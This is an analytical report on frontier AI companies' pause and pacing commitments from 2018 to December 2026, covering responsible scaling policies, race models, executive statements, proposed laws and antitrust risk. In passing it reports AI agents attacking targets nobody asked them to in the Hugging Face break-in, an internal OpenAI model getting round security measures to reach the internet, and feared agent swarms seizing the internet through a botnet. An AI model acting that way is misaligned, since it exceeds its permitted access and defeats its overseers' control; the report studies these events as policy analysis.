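In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

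The 2013 race model shows why this might help. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.1 and of the third by 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the second team drops out, the leader's safety level rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But OpenAI limited its promise to projects that shared its values, where enmity would be low. At an enmity of 0.1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 can take full precautions even if the second team keeps racing. The promise did not cover the rivals OpenAI distrusted, against whom a race would be most dangerous, though helping them win would have been hard to justify.

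The charter named nobody to judge whether another project was safety-conscious or close to success, which left the judgment to OpenAI. It also stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, and a company in that position will seldom see another project about to finish first. If several companies are close together and each expects to win, none of them has to step aside.

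*Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the charter clause as one of the ways OpenAI had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer contain the promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that month that AGI was like a "ring of power" and that the solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. The clause would have done nearly the opposite by putting two leading teams behind one project.

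### Six months in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

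More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). They included Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The companies did not pause, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, had not expected it to stop them. He told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

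Dario Amodei later said that a pause at that time would have been of little use. This is consistent with Anthropic's judgment in September 2023 that Claude 2 and similar systems did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, although the next generation might. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that pause below the safety threshold give up growth without preventing any disaster. A pause in 2023 could still have been useful as practice, since few companies could train such models and they had less revenue to lose than they do now. They might have worked out how to check on one another before they needed to.

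### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, three days before the letter's six months ended. The policy tied a pause to test results rather than to a date. Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3, for example, if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level.

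The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. A model just below the warning level at one test would be just under four-sixths of the dangerous level at the next, so the company would still have time to stop. This works only if the tests can detect the danger and Anthropic has estimated the sixfold margin correctly.

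If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It would resume training only once the safeguards were in place or the warning had proved overcautious. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

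In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but even then Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments. However, Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

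### Who decides, and what rivals can change

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists these among the commitments it was meant to help satisfy.

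OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way.

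| Document | What would cause a halt or delay | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A model approaches a level whose safeguards are not ready | Anthropic | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Each company | No exception |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model at a critical level lacks an adequate case for its safety | Internal company bodies | Use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
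| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards are inadequate for release (High) or for development (Critical) | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model reaches a threshold and Anthropic cannot provide adequate safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards |

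In every case the company judges whether it has reached its own limit. Even an honest company may find that hard to judge in time. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is several months in which each generation of progress takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company that waited three months to confirm this would already have built about three new generations. OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists.

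The 2025 clauses about rivals differ in how soon they would apply. OpenAI would consider adjusting its requirements only after another frontier developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Anthropic's clause, in a footnote, could apply earlier, when a rival was on track to pass a threshold soon without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered its own safeguards in response, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

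Anthropic's justification was that its own contribution would be small if a rival was already creating a serious risk. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model may gain little from a second. It is much less plausible for a system that escapes its developer's control. If one careless company has a 5% chance of causing such a disaster, and a second independently has the same chance, the total risk nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

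### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed sixfold margin with more general requirements and extended the interval between scheduled tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had left too little time to test thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Both revisions kept the duty to pause training and the footnote that allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead.

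In February 2026, Anthropic changed the promise itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its commitment to delay development now applies in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable".

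| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
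| At least one competitor is close and cannot show this | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the kind of race that most worries supporters of a pause. In the first situation, Anthropic promises to use up its lead on safety but not to fall behind, as the leader does in the 2013 model.

The trigger for a delay also comes later than it did in 2023. Under the July 2026 version, models reach the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research could plausibly be a major reason why AI progress had doubled in speed. The 2023 policy could have required a pause over a model that gave dangerous help to terrorists, long before the model could replace a research department. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing level 3 protections whatever its rivals do.

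In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. It described the revision as mostly a clarification. The added sentence makes clear that the company may pause whenever it likes, but does not require it to.

The texts therefore show that Anthropic withdrew its original promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund also say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy contained a commitment to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word. Anthropic did follow the amendment procedure it had announced in 2023. But it had said then that it expected most updates to be incremental, and it called the 2026 version "a comprehensive rewrite". People who gave more weight to the promise to pause than to Anthropic's right to amend it had good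 reason to feel misled.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not establish that it was high. By the time those studies finished, more powerful models were available.
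- The US government had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction in federal policy.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic wrote that it could have made its future safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping a promise is better than quietly redefining it. But the third reason is also an argument for stopping, because the 2023 policy implied that if nobody can secure a sufficiently powerful model, Anthropic should not build one until somebody can.

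The old policy had an effect while its demands were manageable. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. The company removed the duty to pause before the more demanding levels arrived, so it is unknown whether it would have accepted a long and costly halt.

OpenAI also concluded that it could not rule out that a newer model had reached its Critical threshold for hacking ability, and in August 2026 it was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

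### Promises that wait for each other

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay saying it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI replied that governments should decide.

Suppose two companies each sincerely promise to stop as soon as they can verify that the other has stopped. Since neither has stopped yet, both can go on building more powerful systems for years without breaking their word. In the trust dilemma, this is the equilibrium where both race. A company that never intended to stop could make the same promise and behave the same way, so observers cannot tell from continued development whether a company's promise was sincere.

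The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of companies grows, because Anthropic's policy requires strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. If there were five such competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8^5, or 33%. A single secretive company could release Anthropic from its commitment to match the others. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies and will have to use its best judgement.

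Companies could sign an agreement that sets a common date for stopping and takes effect only when every named company has signed. No company would then have to stop first, although each would still need to check that the others had stopped. A company can also show that it is sincere by making its own condition for stopping easier to meet. For example, it could specify what evidence it would accept from a rival, and let outsiders inspect its own work so that rivals could trust it. Anthropic has taken some steps toward outside inspection, with a risk report every three to six months and external review in some circumstances, but its policy does not specify what would count as strong evidence about a competitor.

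OpenAI's position avoids some of these difficulties, because a government can punish a company that refuses to stop. But until a government acts, OpenAI can wait for it, just as Anthropic can wait for its competitors. And no single government can halt developers in every country.

### The defence every company can use

Anthropic defended its 2026 policy by arguing that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It said the company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

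Every company can say the same. If each of five developers believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five have a reason to continue. Each also has a strong financial interest in believing that it is the most careful. Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to prevent this "race to the bottom" by stopping the company from measuring its safety against that of its competitors' models.

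One of the five may still be right, and the race could become more dangerous if that company withdrew. An outside assessor who had examined all five could better judge which. The disadvantage of stopping alone also depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the company is. A delay of a few weeks to finish an important test would rarely let a competitor take the lead, so the defence is a much weaker reason to refuse a short delay than to refuse an indefinite halt.

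The defence also assumes that rivals would not follow. There is some reason to doubt this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and OpenAI says in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But pausing is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than copying a reporting format, so these examples do not show that rivals would have stopped too. Companies can also follow a rival in dropping a commitment. Mowshowitz, describing the reaction to the 2026 revision, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

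## The attempt to agree on a slower pace, July to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic expected to slow down only if its rivals verifiably did the same, while OpenAI thought governments should decide. Over the next five months, employees, chief executives and politicians tried to turn positions like these into an agreement. They produced mostly statements, along with a few promises and several real delays.

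### A request for the means to slow down

The campaign followed months of alarming news. In April, as Axios recounts, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost twenty years. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

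Employees at frontier US AI companies asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. The employees said that leading companies believed they might be close to this, and that nobody could easily predict how much it would speed up progress.

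A copy of the signature list made that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day the list had passed 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

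The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but none of them promised to slow down. This helps to explain the broad support, since the signatories could include both engineers who wanted to stop at once and engineers who wanted the tools as a precaution but expected never to need them. The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees were worried enough to want preparations, but is little evidence of how many would accept a slower pace at their own company.

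Verification tools might be enough if the companies are in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties, which the employees' phrase "governance tools" is broad enough to include.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

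Amodei's plan would leave companies free to go on training models, provided they took enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. It had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, close to that of its own staff, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
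3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the one step a company could take without a partner. That step does not directly slow anything down. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise about its pace, but as of September Anthropic had made no such promise.

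Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff now had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI reached in November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

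These arrangements are the most concrete result of the September essay, and they resemble the measures Fudenberg and Koh recommended to counter secret racing. How much they help depends on whether rivals trust the evaluators' reports and whether the redactions remove facts that rivals need.

The essay also explains why Amodei had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

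### What the other executives endorsed

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter by a technology commentator, that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said yes to the idea within hours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called it a hoax.

Altman agreed to something milder than a slowdown. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditing and shared standards, and warned against both losing control of AI and concentrating it in a few hands. He added that pacing did not mean stopping. A company could adopt all three measures and still develop AI as fast as before, if its testing kept up. Press accounts of the other executives' replies include no date or target rate for a slowdown.

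Endorsing the call required little, as Google's releases that autumn show. After Hassabis had backed the call, Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. This was still consistent with Amodei's definition of pacing if Google had taken enough time over each model.

### One page at the White House

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a gathering of technology executives convened by President Trump. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'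 Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

Neither account mentions any limit on the speed of development, and the list of signatories also suggests that there was none. Huang had rejected Amodei's call less than three weeks before and sat beside Trump at the signing, so he evidently did not think the Accord required Nvidia's customers to slow down and buy fewer chips. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

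Amodei signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions fit, because the Accord extended something like Amodei's first step to six companies, at least on paper, but left out his second and third steps.

The companies may well keep to the Accord. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment kept their pledges when it was in their own interest, and audits cost an AI company far less than a slowdown would. But if the companies keep to the Accord, that will not be evidence that they would keep to an agreement to slow down.

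### Delays that companies imposed on themselves

While executives discussed pacing, two companies held back some of their own work.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its Astra models for two weeks, and later training runs with no date set | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking |
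| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got round security measures and reached the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse need to improve first |

OpenAI gave the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework as one of its reasons for the first delay, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). This suggests that written thresholds can affect what a company does. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

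However, the break-in had just publicly embarrassed OpenAI, so the company might have slowed down even without a framework. The slowdown also did not keep Astra off the market for long. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra among the three strongest public models.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports OpenAI's second delay, which also followed a security failure. In early November, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to wait. The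 rule would be demanding if someone other than the developer judged the case.

Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. According to Lotz, some Anthropic employees believed humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Others strongly disagreed, and Amodei rejected the view and disputed Axios' reporting. Unnamed sources can show that staff disagreed, but not how many held each view.

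### What Anthropic did on 30 November

Six days after that report, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He nevertheless argues for slowing down during what he considers the most dangerous part of AI development.

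Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which it moved from November to January at the earliest. Several headlines wrongly described this as a delay in the model's release. The halt to general releases is a separate measure. Neither measure stops Anthropic from selling its existing models or experimenting with them.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is satisfactory, as it does under its written policies. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it differs from both of OpenAI's delays, which followed failures.

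A transfer of staff may matter more than the six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, and the new assignments have no end date. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate that no company can change. Anthropic is trying to raise that rate while slowing its own progress.

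The delay was long by the industry's standards. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Amodei reasoned that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence that slowing down benefits a company, but it does not support the fear that shareholders will punish any company that does so.

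### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The most original proposal in the second essay is a waiting period required by law. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh thinks no other head of a frontier company had proposed this. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself. During that time it can use the new model for safety and security research, but not to make future models more capable.

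A simple calculation with invented inputs shows what such a wait could do. Suppose a company can build each new model in four weeks with the help of the last one, the pace OpenAI lists among its signs of Critical self-improvement. Suppose also that work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Wait | Time per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 days | 13 |
| 14 days | 42 days | 8.7 |
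| 60 days | 88 days | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 118 days | 3.1 |

The wait restrains a fast developer much more than a slow one. A 14-day wait would add 4% to a generation that took a year of work, but 50% to one that took four weeks. Even if AI could eventually do all the work in a day, a 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year. The rule would therefore slow developers only slightly today and matter more as recursive self-improvement sped up development, which is when safety researchers would most need the time.

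The table overstates the effect because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait. If the older models were almost as good, the company would lose little. A developer could also avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significant". In Anthropic's trial, Anthropic itself decides whether a new model "advances the frontier". Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking its word.

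### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they also want developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold.

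Under a ceiling, companies can race until they reach it and must then stop, whereas a speed limit slows them at once but never requires them to stop. OpenAI expects its ceiling to rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.

Altman and Brockman have a reason for a ceiling even if alignment succeeds. A perfectly aligned system might still be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it. Amodei hopes to gain more time for alignment research, but that would not fully resolve their concern.

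Either kind of limit needs a measure of capability that rivals accept. OpenAI has suggested one based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and Parekh notes that Amodei gave the company credit for it. An agreed measure would help companies tell whether a rival had exceeded the limit. But they would still not know at what level of capability the danger begins, and the climate experiments suggest that this kind of uncertainty can be enough to make cooperation fail.

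### Where the law stands

Amodei wants Congress to turn his proposals into law for companies at or near the frontier. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, Parekh's summary lists three elements:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally;
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or a training run;
- thresholds of capability that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

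The last two would move the final decision from the companies to an outside body, which could stop both a company that disagreed and its competitors.

Congress has passed no such law. A House bill from June, known as GAAIA, would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it followed its own rules. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* pointed out that the bill gave nobody the power to make a company follow the auditors' advice.

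By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
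- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the third therefore addresses speed directly, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. By then, a developer that needed four weeks for each generation could have built about 19 generations.

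Parekh notes that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the prospects for regulation. Trump could still veto a bill, and his administration has said that it would rather work with the companies. States can act without Congress, and Amodei wants any federal law to let them set stricter rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly caused.

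### Who should set the pace

According to Axios, Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that would preserve the current ranking of companies, since it is near the top and its shares had begun trading earlier that month. Licensed testing and inspections also burden small companies more than large ones.

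Parts of the plan do not fit the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company had just advanced the frontier, because a rival that only caught up would not trigger it. A leader that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose a rule that gave its rivals 60 to 90 days to catch up. The charge is stronger against the testing requirements, where much would depend on who granted the licences.

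Dave Karpf, a frequent critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objected to Amodei being the one to give it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He thinks the danger comes from a few unrestrained companies chasing customers and investors, and that regulation can change those incentives.

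Twelve days after Karpf wrote, the White House Accord left the companies to police themselves, which was much of what he had feared. Amodei's second essay partly addresses his concern by proposing that governments and licensed outsiders have the power to stop a training run. For now, though, the executives still decide, and Anthropic itself set its six weeks and its 14 days and chose its evaluators.

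Others object that the measures are far too weak. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reported that some safety researchers who have broken with the company argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI.

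Amodei's defence is that a successful and careful company leads others to raise their standards. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's safety standard is badly inadequate, so a race towards it is a poor reason to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but thinks a leader has more influence.

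The critics' best argument is that the delays are too short. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. A six-week delay is about 12% of one year, and it applies to only one company. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, says the slowdown would have to last for years and would require a deal with China.

### How far the lead over China stretches

Supporters of racing usually answer that the United States cannot slow down for long without losing its lead. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months most of the time. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would reach a dangerous level of capability 6 to 12 months after American companies would have reached it without slowing down. On these figures, American restraint alone could delay that level by at most 12 months. That is the low end of the year or two that Amodei wanted, and it would use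 up the entire lead.

The argument is weak against a delay by one company, because the lead that matters is the best American developer's, and OpenAI or Google can keep developing while Anthropic waits. It applies with full force only to a slowdown by the whole American industry.

It also treats China's speed as fixed, but Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if the frontier slowed. American policy also affects their supply of chips. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips. If such controls doubled the American lead to between one and two years, American companies could in principle gain the time he asked for.

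But chip controls may make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei's third step asks the United States to seek China's cooperation without loosening export controls. A Chinese government that expected the controls to keep it permanently behind would have reason to see pacing as a way to lock in American dominance. China would then be the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the laggard may race even when the leader pauses. China might still agree if it feared losing control of AI more than coming second, but the two governments' talks give only slight evidence of whether it does.

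After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

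None of these statements sets a pace for development. Either government could use the hotline to warn the other about an accident or an escaped system, which could lower the risk that the other mistakes the event for an attack. But the hotline depends on each side choosing to report, and it doesn't let either side find out what the other is training.

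## Whether an agreement would be lawful and could be checked

Six days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Rivals who want to stop together therefore need an agreement the courts will accept and a way to check that everyone is keeping it.

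### Why a joint pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering any justification. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output.

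A joint pause could count as an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers this the most serious legal risk in safety cooperation. Courts have made exceptions, for example for sports teams, which must agree on common rules to have any matches to sell. AI companies could not easily use that argument, since they can sell their models without agreeing to pause. They might do better to argue that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn them without examining them more closely.

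Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition generally serves the public. Supporters of an AI pause make a similar argument, that competition makes the product dangerous.

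Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought or sold the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

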